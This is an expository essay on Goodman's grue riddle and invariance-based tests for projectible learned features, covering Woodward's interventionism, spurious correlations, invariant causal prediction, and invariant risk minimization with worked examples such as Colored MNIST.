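# Invariance across environments as a test for projectible learned features, and what it would show about moral ones

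## Goodman's riddle and the proposal to answer it with invariance

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about which patterns in past observations people may reasonably extend to unobserved cases, and why. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first raised it in the 1940s. Engineers who train machine-learning systems now face a practical version of it, because a system picks up many patterns from its training data and only some of them carry over to new data. Some of these engineers have proposed a test based on invariance, which is to trust the patterns that stay the same when circumstances change.

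Goodman's riddle is "new" in contrast to David Hume's. In the eighteenth century, Hume pointed out that what has happened puts no logical restriction on what will happen, so no observations can guarantee a prediction. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture published in 1955, Goodman set this worry aside because to demand such a guarantee is to demand knowledge nobody can have. He compared induction with deduction, where we justify a particular inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and justify the rules by showing that they yield the inferences we accept, adjusting each to the other until they agree. Goodman thought induction needed only the same treatment, but its rules turned out to be hard to write down.

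### Green, grue and bleen

Only some generalizations gain support from their instances. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think other pieces do. But if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men are third sons, although the two inferences have the same form. Goodman called generalizations like the one about copper lawlike, or projectible, meaning that an instance makes both the generalization and its further instances more credible. A predicate (a word or condition that sorts cases) is projectible when it is reasonable to extend regularities that involve it from observed cases to new ones.

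One might hope that the third sons are an oddity which a small repair to the rule would exclude. Goodman's invented predicate "grue" removes that hope. Fix some future time t. A thing is grue if it is examined before t and green, or not so examined and blue. No stone has to change colour for this. A grue emerald that a jeweller looked at last year is an ordinary green emerald, and a grue emerald that nobody looks at until after t is an ordinary blue one. (The common paraphrase "green until t and blue afterwards" suggests a stone that turns blue overnight, which is a different predicate.)

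Suppose t is midnight tonight and a gemologist has examined a thousand emeralds, all green. Each one satisfies the first half of the definition of "grue", so each is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Examining more emeralds before t would not favour either hypothesis, because "green" and "grue" apply to exactly the same objects among those examined before t. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined tomorrow will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

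The problem gets worse because anyone can define new predicates to suit a prediction. Goodman defined "emerose" to apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. All emeroses examined so far are grue, so by the simple rule they support the prediction that roses examined after t will be blue. With suitably chosen predicates, the same green emeralds support any prediction about anything.

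Almost everybody's first reaction is that "grue" is cheating because its definition contains a date. Goodman's reply uses a companion predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before t if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. The four words line up like this:

| Word | Applies, among things examined before t, to those that are | Applies, among all other things, to those that are |
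|---|---|---|
| green | green | green |
| blue | blue | blue |
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |

Someone who starts with "green" and "blue" needs a date to define "grue" and "bleen". But suppose a person grows up with "grue" and "bleen" as the basic words. For that person, a thing is green if it is examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen. In the table, the green things are the grue ones in the left-hand column and the bleen ones in the right-hand column. So to this speaker "green" is the contrived word that needs a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) concludes that the two languages are symmetrical in all their syntactic and semantic properties, so no syntactic or semantic rule can tell good predicates from bad ones. Banning any mention of particular times and places does not work either. "All grass is green" is equivalent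 to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green", and a ban on every hypothesis with such an equivalent would rule out all hypotheses.

Goodman also considered a reply that resembles the invariance test, because it looks at whether the same sort of pattern holds elsewhere. The copper hypothesis may be lawlike because of evidence about other materials. Pieces of iron agree with one another in conductivity, and so do pieces of rubber, whereas the men within other lecture audiences differ in how many older brothers they have. Goodman answered that the evidence about iron bears on copper only through a broader hypothesis, that things of the same material are uniform in conductivity. A rival hypothesis, that things which are either all of the same material or all on one desk are uniform in conductivity, would extend the same evidence to the odds and ends on the desk. To prefer the sensible hypothesis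 we must already know which of the two is lawlike, so the original problem arises again for the broader hypotheses.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have projected many more hypotheses that use "green", or a word true of the same things, than hypotheses that use "grue". When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other.

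### From words to learned features

Entrenchment requires a history of use, which a quantity that a neural network first computed last week does not have. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) emphasizes that the riddle concerns scientific theorizing at large, and that a solution that disposes of "grue" alone would not be enough. In machine learning, the counterpart of a predicate is a learned feature, a quantity that a trained model computes from its input and uses to sort cases. The model computes it because it helped on the training data, but it may not help elsewhere. Like "grue", a feature can fit the observed cases yet group them in a contrived way that fails on new ones.

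The no-free-lunch theorem in machine learning gives the worry a mathematical form. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, sketches the proof for the simplest setting, in which a learner must work out a yes-or-no concept from a finite set of labelled examples. For any concept C, there is a second concept, C′, that agrees with C on every training example and gives the opposite answer on every other case. The training data are the same for both, so the learner arrives at the same rule. If that rule classifies m new examples correctly when C is the truth, it gets all m wrong when C′ is. Because every concept can be paired with another in this way, any learner's accuracy on new cases, averaged over all possible concepts, is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

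C′ is the "grue" version of C. Machine-learning researchers had usually read the theorem as a restatement of Hume's problem of induction. Lauc argues that Goodman's riddle is the better comparison, because the data support too many conclusions rather than none. The theorem's average gives grue-like concepts the same weight as ordinary ones, and nobody believes the world is like that. But rejecting equal weights doesn't settle which concepts to favour, and a learner must favour some over others to do better than chance.

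*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a hypothetical image classifier trained on labelled photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier does very well in training but fails on an easy photograph of a cow on a beach, because it has learned to call green landscapes cows and beige landscapes camels. It uses the colour of the ground as its feature instead of the shape of the animal, which its makers wanted it to use.

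The photographs can also come from several environments, which are conditions, places, times or populations in which someone measures the same variables, each with its own probability distribution. In an invented example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand in pasture, and 90% in another's. If we also assume, to simplify the arithmetic, that cows and camels are equally common and that camels appear in desert as often as cows appear in pasture, then a green background indicates a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. A cow-shaped outline is equally reliable in both. In the pooled photographs the background is right 85% of the time and looks like an excellent feature, but keeping the two sets apart shows that its relation to the target (the label the classifier has to predict) differs between the countries. Arjovsky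 and colleagues object to the usual practice of shuffling all the data together before training because it destroys the information that would show whether a pattern is stable.

A spurious feature is one that predicts the target in the training data through a relation that changes or reverses elsewhere. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-recognition service on pictures of cows in different settings. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "no person", but no animal.

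Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife, at 20 sites in the American Southwest. A network they trained on images from some of the sites misclassified 19.06% of new images from those sites and 41.04% of images from the other sites. The mix of species was similar across the two groups of sites, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at the new sites. So the background was only part of the problem, and some of what the network had learned about the animals themselves also did not carry over well. These results, from image classifiers of 2018, show that the failure in the cow story happens with real data, but not how often it happens in newer systems.

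Anyone who looks at the picture of the beach cow can tell which feature the classifier should have used, but Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, considers features that nobody can check by looking. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model. In a famous case, a network labeled a photograph of a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that no human can see. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, which Buckner reviews, indicate that the features behind such errors really do predict the label, although many researchers had attributed the errors to noise that the network had memorized. Networks trained only on adversarial images did well on natural ones, and removing the humanly invisible features from the training data made networks harder to fool but also less accurate.

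Buckner recognizes Goodman's question in whether anyone should project features that no human perceives. W. V. Quine defended our taste for predicates like "green" by appealing to evolution. Creatures whose sense of similarity matched useful regularities survived, so our own sense of similarity deserves some trust. That defence does not extend to features we don't perceive, but this does not show that they are bad. Buckner allows that some may be real patterns that human senses happen to miss, as we miss colours that some birds can see. Others may be artefacts, products of the processing that still carry information. Buckner's own example is a migraine aura that the flicker of sunlight reliably gave him on one cycling route through a German forest. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it would be a mistake to call it a feature of the forest.

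Two of the ways Buckner suggests for telling artefacts from real features are close to invariance. The first, which he calls triangulation, is to train many different kinds of model on the same data and see whether the same feature keeps turning up. This would catch quirks of a particular network but not the pasture, which any competent learner would find in those photographs. Catching the pasture requires varying the data. The second is intervention, which means changing the feature and seeing whether anything else changes with it, as when treating the migraine leaves the trees unchanged.

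### The proposal

Put as an argument, the suggestion that invariance answers the riddle for learned features runs as follows.

1. Fit to the training data does not separate projectible features from gerrymandered ones, since a gerrymandered feature can fit those data just as well.
2. The relation between a gerrymandered feature and the target shifts when the environment changes.
3. The relation between a projectible feature and the target stays the same.
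4. Data from several environments, if kept apart, can reveal whether a relation shifts.
5. So we should test features for constancy across environments and project the ones that pass.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3, but there is also a gap before step 5. A learner has data only from its training environments, while its predictions are supposed to hold across a wider set, the target environments. A relation that was constant in every training environment may still change in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues say explicitly that constancy in training should extend to new environments only under certain conditions. Invariant risk minimization, their method for finding invariant features, has to assume those conditions.

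"Invariant Risk Minimization" calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. On its own, this definition restates Goodman's riddle, because we expect future emeralds to be green and not grue, and Goodman wanted to know what justifies the difference. The proposal adds something only when it replaces the future, which nobody can inspect, with a range of environments that can be inspected. Goodman would have had no objection in principle to this change, since he regarded prediction from past to future as one narrow case of projecting from any set of cases to others. But the emeralds are a harder case than the paper's example of recognizing cows in photographs. Some of the cows are not on grass, so the photographs already include the cow's shape without the usual background, whereas every green emerald examined before t is also grue.

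The first question is therefore whether the test works, and on what assumptions. The second is what passing it would show about a moral feature. Suppose a language model computes a quantity that rises when a text describes cruelty, and suppose its relation to judgments that an act is wrong stays the same in Spanish and Swahili, in court records and gossip, and among people raised in very different societies. It is a further claim that the feature tracks something real, meaning that it responds to a property because the property is there and would have differed if the property had. The second question is whether stability across environments could ever establish that claim on its own.

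## Woodward on generalizations that stay invariant under intervention

Philosophy of science has an older idea similar to trusting whatever stays the same under change. James Woodward came to it from a puzzle about explanation. Many philosophers held that to explain something is to derive it from a law of nature, and they took a law to be a generalization that has no exceptions and names no particular place or time. Biology, psychology and economics have very few generalizations like that, yet they seem to explain things. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward 1997) proposed that explanation needs invariance instead of laws, and *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) worked the proposal out in detail.

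### What counts as an intervention

For Woodward, a good explanation of an outcome shows how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. It therefore describes a relation that someone could in principle use to control the outcome. But carelessly changing one thing changes others too, so he needs a strict notion of changing a variable and nothing else, which he calls an intervention.

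Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug makes patients recover. Giving the drug is an intervention on the variable "takes the drug" only if it meets four conditions. First, the doctor's action must change whether the patient takes the drug, and must be the whole reason for that change. Second, the hypothesis under test must predict a different outcome after the change. Third, the action must affect recovery only through the drug. This condition fails if patients learn that they are in the treatment group and recover because they feel hopeful. Fourth, the action must not be correlated with other causes of recovery, as it would be if the doctor gave the drug to the healthier patients. The fourth condition doesn't apply to causes that lie on the path from the drug to recovery. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the doctor's action can be correlated with the bacterium's death and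 still be an intervention.

A natural process that meets these conditions is also an intervention, even if no human is involved, which is why scientists speak of natural experiments. Woodward's definition uses causal words, and he admits that it cannot reduce causation to something simpler, but he denies that it is circular in a damaging way. To find out whether the drug causes recovery, the doctor has to know what made patients take it and what else affects recovery, but doesn't need to know already whether the drug does.

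Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates. His standard example of one that is not invariant is "all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes". This may have been true, but putting a penny in the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime.

### A spring and its elastic limit

Hooke's law for a spring is F = −kx, where x is the distance the spring is stretched, F is the force with which it pulls back, and k is a constant that measures that spring's stiffness. The minus sign means that the force acts against the stretch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses this law to show that invariance has a range, the set of changes under which a relation continues to hold.

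An invented spring has k = 100 newtons per metre and an elastic limit (the stretch beyond which it won't return to its old length) of 20 centimetres. When stretched by 5 centimetres, it pulls back with 5 newtons, and when stretched by 10, it pulls back with 10. Each stretch is an intervention on x, and the formula gives the right force each time. At 30 centimetres the formula gives 30 newtons, but the metal has permanently deformed and the real force is smaller. If the spring is stretched until it snaps, it exerts no force.

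The formula explains the spring's force within its range. The spring is pulling with 5 newtons because someone has stretched it by 5 centimetres, and it would have pulled with 10 if they had stretched it by 10. The formula's failure at 30 centimetres doesn't undermine this explanation. Woodward argues that building the limit into the formula to make it an exceptionless law ("for stretches up to 20 centimetres, F = −kx") explains nothing further, because it still doesn't give the force beyond the limit. A theory of how metal deforms would be a real improvement, because it would cover both sides of the limit. He thinks the same is true of explanations in physics. Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism break down at scales where quantum effects matter, but nineteenth-century physicists explained a great deal with them without knowing where they would fail. They only had to know that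 the case they were explaining was inside the range.

Woodward also drops the rule against naming particular places and times. Aristotle is supposed to have thought that all freely falling bodies move toward the centre of the earth. According to Woodward, Aristotle was wrong about the facts, but mentioning a particular place was not in itself a mistake. So this account doesn't disqualify "grue" merely because its definition contains a date.

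### The same correlation in every town

Suppose that changes in atmospheric pressure cause both storms and barometer readings. A falling needle is then a good sign of a storm, though it doesn't cause one. Suppose also that researchers collect records from fifty towns, and in every town a storm follows a falling needle nine times out of ten. In these records, the relation is constant across populations.

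Woodward imagines a different test. A random number generator unconnected with the weather decides whether the barometer needle goes high or low, and someone moves it there by hand and nails it in place. If storms come on one day in ten in that region, they will follow about one in ten of the "low" settings. The nine-in-ten rule no longer holds, because the needle's position no longer depends on the pressure.

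Either of these is easily confused with a third property, stability across background conditions, which a relation has if it would survive changes in things other than its own variables. Woodward notes that the barometer correlation would survive a change in the position of Mars or in the leadership of China, and so would the generalization about Clinton's dimes. Every generalization, however accidental, is stable under some changes of this sort, so for explanation he also requires that the relation survive interventions on its own variables.

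The Phillips curve is a real case that resembles the barometer. It is a trade-off between unemployment and inflation that appeared in records from many Western countries between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries. Some economists inferred that a government could lower unemployment by raising inflation. Robert Lucas argued that it could not, because workers and employers would come to expect the higher prices and the curve would shift. If Lucas was right, a relation that had held for a century in many countries would have failed once a government tried to use it.

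Constancy across places is weaker than Woodward's invariance, and it is evidence for invariance only if some of the places contain the relevant intervention, or something close to one. If the fifty towns had included one more, where children play with the barometers or a faulty batch of needles drifts at random, the needle there would predict storms no better than chance, and comparing the towns would show that the relation fails under intervention. Another hundred ordinary towns would add almost nothing. The same holds for the cows and camels of Arjovsky and colleagues. If 90% of the cows had been on pasture in both countries, the background would have looked just as constant as the shape of the cow.

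The comparison can also lead us to reject a causal relation. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, in which a driver works out how a car's speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. The relation is accurate on a flat, dry road, but hills, headwinds and dirty spark plugs disrupt it. Data from the Netherlands and Switzerland would give different curves. Pressing the pedal makes the car go faster in both countries, but a test that rejected every relation that varies from place to place would reject this one.

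### What Woodward takes from machine learning

Researchers often cannot intervene and must work out from observation alone what an intervention would do. In *Flagpoles anyone?*, Woodward (2022) turned to machine learning for ways of doing this. He used an old puzzle in which we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, or the height from the shadow and the angle, but only the first calculation explains its result. Interventions would reveal this direction of explanation, since shortening the pole shortens the shadow, while blocking the shadow leaves the pole unchanged. Yet people judge the direction correctly without touching the pole, and Woodward asked what they rely on.

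One clue to causal direction is that one conditional probability stays constant across regions while the reverse one changes. Suppose that altitude affects rainfall, and that high ground is wet with probability 0.8 and low ground with probability 0.2. In a region where half the land is high, 80% of the wet places are on high ground. In a region where only a tenth of the land is high, 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, are. The probability of rain given altitude is the same in both regions, but the probability of high ground given rain differs. Woodward proves that if the first probability stays constant when the proportion of high ground changes, the second normally cannot. So, if the only two possibilities are that altitude causes rain or that rain causes altitude, the direction in which the probability stays constant is the causal one.

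Woodward cites the economist Kevin Hoover, who applied this reasoning to money and prices. Hoover looked at periods in which the US Federal Reserve changed its policy on the money supply. If the money supply causes the price level, the relation between them should have stayed stable across those changes, but he found that it did not. He did find evidence that prices affect the money supply.

Another procedure needs no shift. It assumes that one variable is some function of the other plus noise, and fits such an equation in each direction. The leftover noise is statistically independent of the presumed cause in the true direction, but usually not in the wrong one. On data sets where the answer is already known, methods of this type are right about 70 to 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. One of them correctly identified altitude as a cause of rainfall from German data.

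These methods are 70 to 80% accurate, so they provide useful hints but not proof. They also assume that the two variables have no hidden common cause, an assumption the barometer case violates. Woodward holds that a shift in a variable helps show causation only if it comes from something like an intervention. If atmospheric pressure moved the needle, a matching change in storms doesn't show that the needle affects them.

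### Depth and degree

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, argue that some explanations are better than others because their generalizations stay invariant under a wider range of changes. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², relates the height h of a drop in metres to the time t it takes in seconds. It explains why a stone dropped from 20 metres lands after about two seconds, but it fails on Mars and for heights that are large compared with the earth's radius. Newton's laws also give the time of fall in those cases, because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. Hitchcock and Woodward count the Newtonian explanation as deeper because we can use it to work out what would happen if the mass and radius were different.

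Depth in this sense doesn't depend on how many things a generalization covers. The conjunction of Galileo's law and a law about gases covers more systems than either law alone, but it adds no information about falling stones. Similarly, a rule about a neural circuit found in only one species of snail can be as invariant as a rule about a circuit that snails share with humans.

A generalization that survives no intervention on its variables, like the one about the dimes, explains nothing. Above that threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another, and these can conflict. A rule of thumb from measurements on one kind of plant may predict that plant's height better than a deep theory of plant growth does. The comparison is easy if one generalization holds under all the changes that another does and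 more besides, but in many pairs each holds under some changes that break the other. People then have to judge which changes matter, and Woodward thinks this depends on the subject. Economists, for example, worry about a relation that breaks when people's information changes, but not about one that only brain surgery would break.

If this is right, a test for invariance cannot sort features neatly into good and bad. An animal's outline may predict the label in any country and against any background, but fail when the photo is taken from above. Knowing which changes a feature survives is more useful than knowing that it is "invariant", and someone has to decide which changes to try.

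### Whether the counterfactuals need laws

Woodward relies on statements about what would happen under interventions that nobody may ever carry out. The philosopher Stathis Psillos and others have objected that something must make such statements true, and that the obvious candidate is a law of nature. On this view, the spring would pull with 10 newtons at 10 centimetres because of the laws governing metal, so laws still provide the explanation and Woodward has only left them implicit.

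According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replies that we can ask why such a statement holds, and that ordinary science answers the question. A bottle would fall if I let go of it, and Newton's theory of gravitation explains why. Woodward sees no need for a metaphysical explanation as well. This seems adequate for springs and bottles, but it works less well for the most basic generalizations, where there is no deeper theory to appeal to.

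The dispute matters less for choosing features, because a relation can hold or fail whatever makes it do so. The harder problem is evidence. Someone who has stretched the spring to 5 and 10 centimetres and predicts what it would do at 7 is extending a pattern from observed cases to an unobserved one, and Goodman asked what justifies this.

### Who chooses the variables

Woodward's test starts from a generalization whose variables somebody has already picked. Goodman's trouble began one step earlier, with the picking. Hitchcock and Woodward run into it themselves when they "Goodmanize" Galileo's law. Writing a for 4.9, the contrived version is

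h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at².

If the special heights are 5, 10 and 20 metres, one bracket is zero at each of them, so the product is zero and the formula agrees with Galileo's. At 6 metres the product is 1 × (−4) × (−14) = 56, so the contrived law gives the time for a fall from 62 metres, about 3.6 seconds, when the stone really takes 1.1.

The contrived law does survive some interventions, such as raising the stone from 5 metres to 10. Hitchcock and Woodward reject it anyway, because they require an explanatory relation to hold under every intervention in some neighbourhood of the actual value. They are right to reject it, since it is false just above 5 metres. But their requirement does not help an experimenter who has dropped stones only from 5, 10 and 20 metres decide what to expect at 6. Dropping one from 6 metres would refute this law, but not a slightly longer one with a further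 bracket for 6.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues this point using a contrived variable that fits every case. She starts with a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red and now pecks at a scarlet target. Most people think "the target was red" explains this better than "the target was scarlet". Woodward counts almost anything that can take at least two values as a variable, so he has to explain this preference some other way. Franklin-Hall considers three standards he has used or hinted at: the values of the cause should match the values of the effect one to one, they should cover all the ways the effect could come about, and the relation should be stable across background conditions.

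Franklin-Hall then builds a variable that meets all three standards perfectly. It takes the value "yes" if the target is red and the light is good and the pigeon's optic nerve is intact, or if someone provides food and the air carries the smell, or if someone tickles the pigeon's chin under suitable conditions, and so on for every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. Otherwise it takes the value "no". Because the variable already includes all the background conditions, no change in them can break its link with pecking. Franklin-Hall puts its stability on a par with that of the laws of physics. It meets the standards better than "red" does, yet no scientist would use it. Nobody could write it down without first knowing, for every possible circumstance, whether the pigeon would peck.

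Franklin-Hall concedes in a footnote that this variable counts as a jumble of unrelated conditions joined by "or" only in a language that divides up causes as ours does. This is the symmetry Goodman found between "green" and "grue". The same applies to learned features, because a network with enough capacity can also compute such a variable. A feature that memorized the right label for every training example would have exactly the same relation to the target in all the training environments.

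Woodward's definition of an intervention applies only to variables that it makes sense to change. Nobody has a coherent idea of what it would be to change a raven into a kitten, so "animal", with the values trout, kitten and raven, is not a variable on which anyone can intervene. "Grue" meets this requirement. A green stone in a closed drawer is grue if someone looks at it before t and bleen if nobody does. So someone can change whether a stone is grue either by painting it or by opening the drawer and looking at it before t. Only painting changes the light that the stone reflects.

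This seems to count against "grue". Hitchcock and Woodward consider it a weakness in a generalization if it holds when we set a variable one way but fails when we set it another way, as happens when a gardener gives a plant its whole season's water on the last day. The relation between being green and reflecting green light has no such weakness. But a speaker of the grue language can define "grue light" as light that is green and comes from a stone examined before t, or is blue and comes from any other stone. Being grue then goes with reflecting grue light whether somebody paints the stone or opens the drawer, but the contrivance is now in the target instead of the feature.

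Franklin-Hall sketches some ways out and is satisfied with none. Philosophers could accept whatever variables scientists use, but that would describe good practice without explaining it. They could follow David Lewis and say that some properties are simply more natural than others, but Woodward wants to avoid such metaphysical commitments. Or they could follow John Campbell and prefer the variables that people can manipulate. We can change what someone does far more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons, which might be why psychological explanations of behaviour appeal to us.

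Woodward discussed variable choice in a 2016 paper, and his flagpole paper offers a similar guideline. The quantities that a theory treats as starting points should be statistically independent, and if they aren't, it may be worth looking for different ones. If we start with the shadow's length and the sun's angle, the two vary together all day in just such a way that the pole's height always comes out the same. Starting with the pole's height and the sun's angle removes the coincidence. Woodward presents the guideline as a constraint that can be overridden, and he says it is an empirical question whether the world contains variables that satisfy it.

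The guideline is a good one and shows that the choice of variables need not be arbitrary, but its justification is close to Goodman's. We trust variables of this kind because theories that used them have worked so far, just as Goodman trusted "green" because people had projected it so often. Woodward's record is better because it consists of predictions that held up under intervention, but relying on it for the next variable is still a projection from past cases.

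## How a learner selects features that stay predictive across environments

When someone has already chosen which variables to measure, the learner's task is to find the ones whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. With only a few variables, it can try every combination. That doesn't work for photographs or text, where a single pixel or letter means very little, so the learner has to construct its features and look for stable ones at the same time.

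### Searching through sets of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, described a method for the simple case, which they call invariant causal prediction. They link it to causes through structural equation models. Such a model has one equation for each variable, which sets the variable's value from its direct causes and some random noise. A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues has three variables, and the arrow means that the right-hand side determines the left:

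X₁ ← noise with variance s

Y ← X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

We might read X₁ as rainfall, Y as the level of a river and X₂ as the reading on a water gauge. The target is Y. If s is 10 in one training environment and 20 in another, the best linear rules for predicting Y have these coefficients:

| Variables in the rule | Environment with s = 10 | Environment with s = 20 |
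|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the rule based on rainfall is the same in both environments. Ordinary training (ERM, which minimizes average error on the pooled data) would choose the rule with both variables, because the gauge follows the river closely. That rule's average squared error is below 1, compared with 10 or 20 for rainfall alone. But if the gauge jams at 1,000,000, the rule that uses it is wrong by more than 900,000, while the rainfall rule works as before.

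The direct causes of a target pass this test because the target's equation contains only those causes and its own noise. If environments differ because something has interfered with other variables, the equations for those variables change but the target's does not. The distribution of the target, given all its direct causes, is therefore the same in every environment. Indirect causes may fail the test. If rain raises a river only by saturating the soil, draining the fields will alter the relation between rain and river but not the one between soil water and river. The argument also requires that nothing interferes with the target directly and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes.

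The method of Peters and colleagues infers direct causes from invariance. For every subset of the measured variables, it tests whether one regression fits the target in all the environments, with errors that have the same distribution in each. It then reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passed. The full set of direct causes should be among the passing subsets, so a variable in all of them should be a direct cause. The user can set in advance how much risk of a false report to accept, and doesn't need to know what made the environments different. If the environments don't differ, many subsets pass but share no variable, so the method reports nothing.

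Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with gene-knockout data. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more when researchers had disabled other genes than in the ordinary measurements. Once they took a second gene's activity into account, that of YPL273W, the difference between the two kinds of data was no longer significant. So YPL273W passes the test as a predictor of YMR321C, at least approximately.

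The test is so strict that even rainfall would fail it in the river example, because the river's own noise has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the leftover errors differ. The search is also slow, since 20 variables have more than a million subsets.

### Learning the feature as well

In theory, invariant risk minimization (IRM) removes both obstacles. In its model, a representation Φ turns an input X into a feature, and a classifier w turns the feature into a prediction. The combined predictor, w∘Φ, applies Φ and then w. Rᵉ is a predictor's average error in environment e. Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single w minimizes Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every one of them.

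With the usual ways of measuring error, the best classifier predicts the average target value among the inputs that share a feature value. The definition is therefore equivalent to a condition on averages:

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in any two environments, for every feature value h that occurs in both.

For the cows and camels, this means that among pictures with a given outline the proportion of cows is the same in both countries. The condition concerns only the average, so the river's changing noise no longer matters and rainfall passes. But a feature that ignores the input can pass too. If half the pictures in each country show cows, a feature that takes the same value for every picture has an unchanging relation to the label and no use. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest training error:

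Minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, on condition that in each training environment e no other classifier w′ makes Rᵉ(w′∘Φ) lower.

This is hard to compute, because checking a single candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with an approximation called IRMv1. They let Φ produce the prediction itself and reduced the classifier to multiplication by a number w, fixed at 1:

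Minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The slope measures whether scaling the predictions up or down a little would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the classifier is not optimal there, and the method adds the squared slope to the total. λ sets how much this penalty counts, and at λ = 0 the method is ERM.

A simpler remedy would be to minimize the worst error among the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, so in the river example the learner would still use the gauge.

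### Two bits

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduced the problem to a case small enough to work out by hand. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner receives two bits, each +1 or −1. The digit bit differs from Y 25% of the time in every environment. The colour bit differs from Y 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, but 90% at test. The error, or loss, is half the squared difference between the prediction and Y.

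ERM sees pooled data in which colour is wrong 15% of the time. When both bits are +1, the probability that Y is +1 is

(0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 0.944,

so the best prediction is 0.944 − 0.056 = 0.889. When the digit bit is +1 and the colour bit is −1, the same calculation gives −0.308. The sign of the prediction is always the sign of the colour bit, and the digit only changes its size. This is the right choice for the pooled data, where the average loss is about 0.218. At test it is a disaster:

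| Digit bit | Colour bit | Share of pooled training cases | Share of test cases | ERM's prediction when Y = +1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 63.75% | 7.5% | 0.889 | 0.006 |
| right | wrong | 11.25% | 67.5% | −0.308 | 0.855 |
| wrong | right | 21.25% | 2.5% | 0.308 | 0.240 |
| wrong | wrong | 3.75% | 22.5% | −0.889 | 1.784 |

ERM's total loss is 0.985 when we weight each loss by its share of the test cases. This is much worse than the loss of 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

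IRM rejects colour because no single colour-based rule is best in both training environments. If the colour bit is +1, the average of Y is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. The IRMv1 penalty detects this through the slope of the loss as predictions are scaled up. Predicting 0.7 times the colour bit gives a slope of −0.07 in the first environment, where the predictions are too close to zero, and +0.07 in the second, where they are too far from it. If the digit bit is +1, the average of Y is 0.5 in both environments, so predicting half the digit bit gives a slope of zero in each. The loss of this predictor is ½ (0.75 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 1.5²) = 0.375 in both training and test. Only this predictor and the constant zero satisfy IRM's condition in this example, and IRM picks the digit because its loss is lower.

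### Coloured digits

The two bits are an abstract version of an experiment in the 2019 IRM paper called Colored MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image by whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured the images red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. They then trained small neural networks, with these results:

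| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network relied mostly on colour and did far worse than chance at test. The IRM network's accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower in training but almost 50 points higher at test, within about six points of a network that never saw colour.

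The comparison favors IRM, though. According to Kamath and colleagues, a random search chose the IRM network's settings (such as λ) to maximize the minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test one. Nobody preparing for an unknown environment can choose settings this way. The ERM networks had arbitrary settings.

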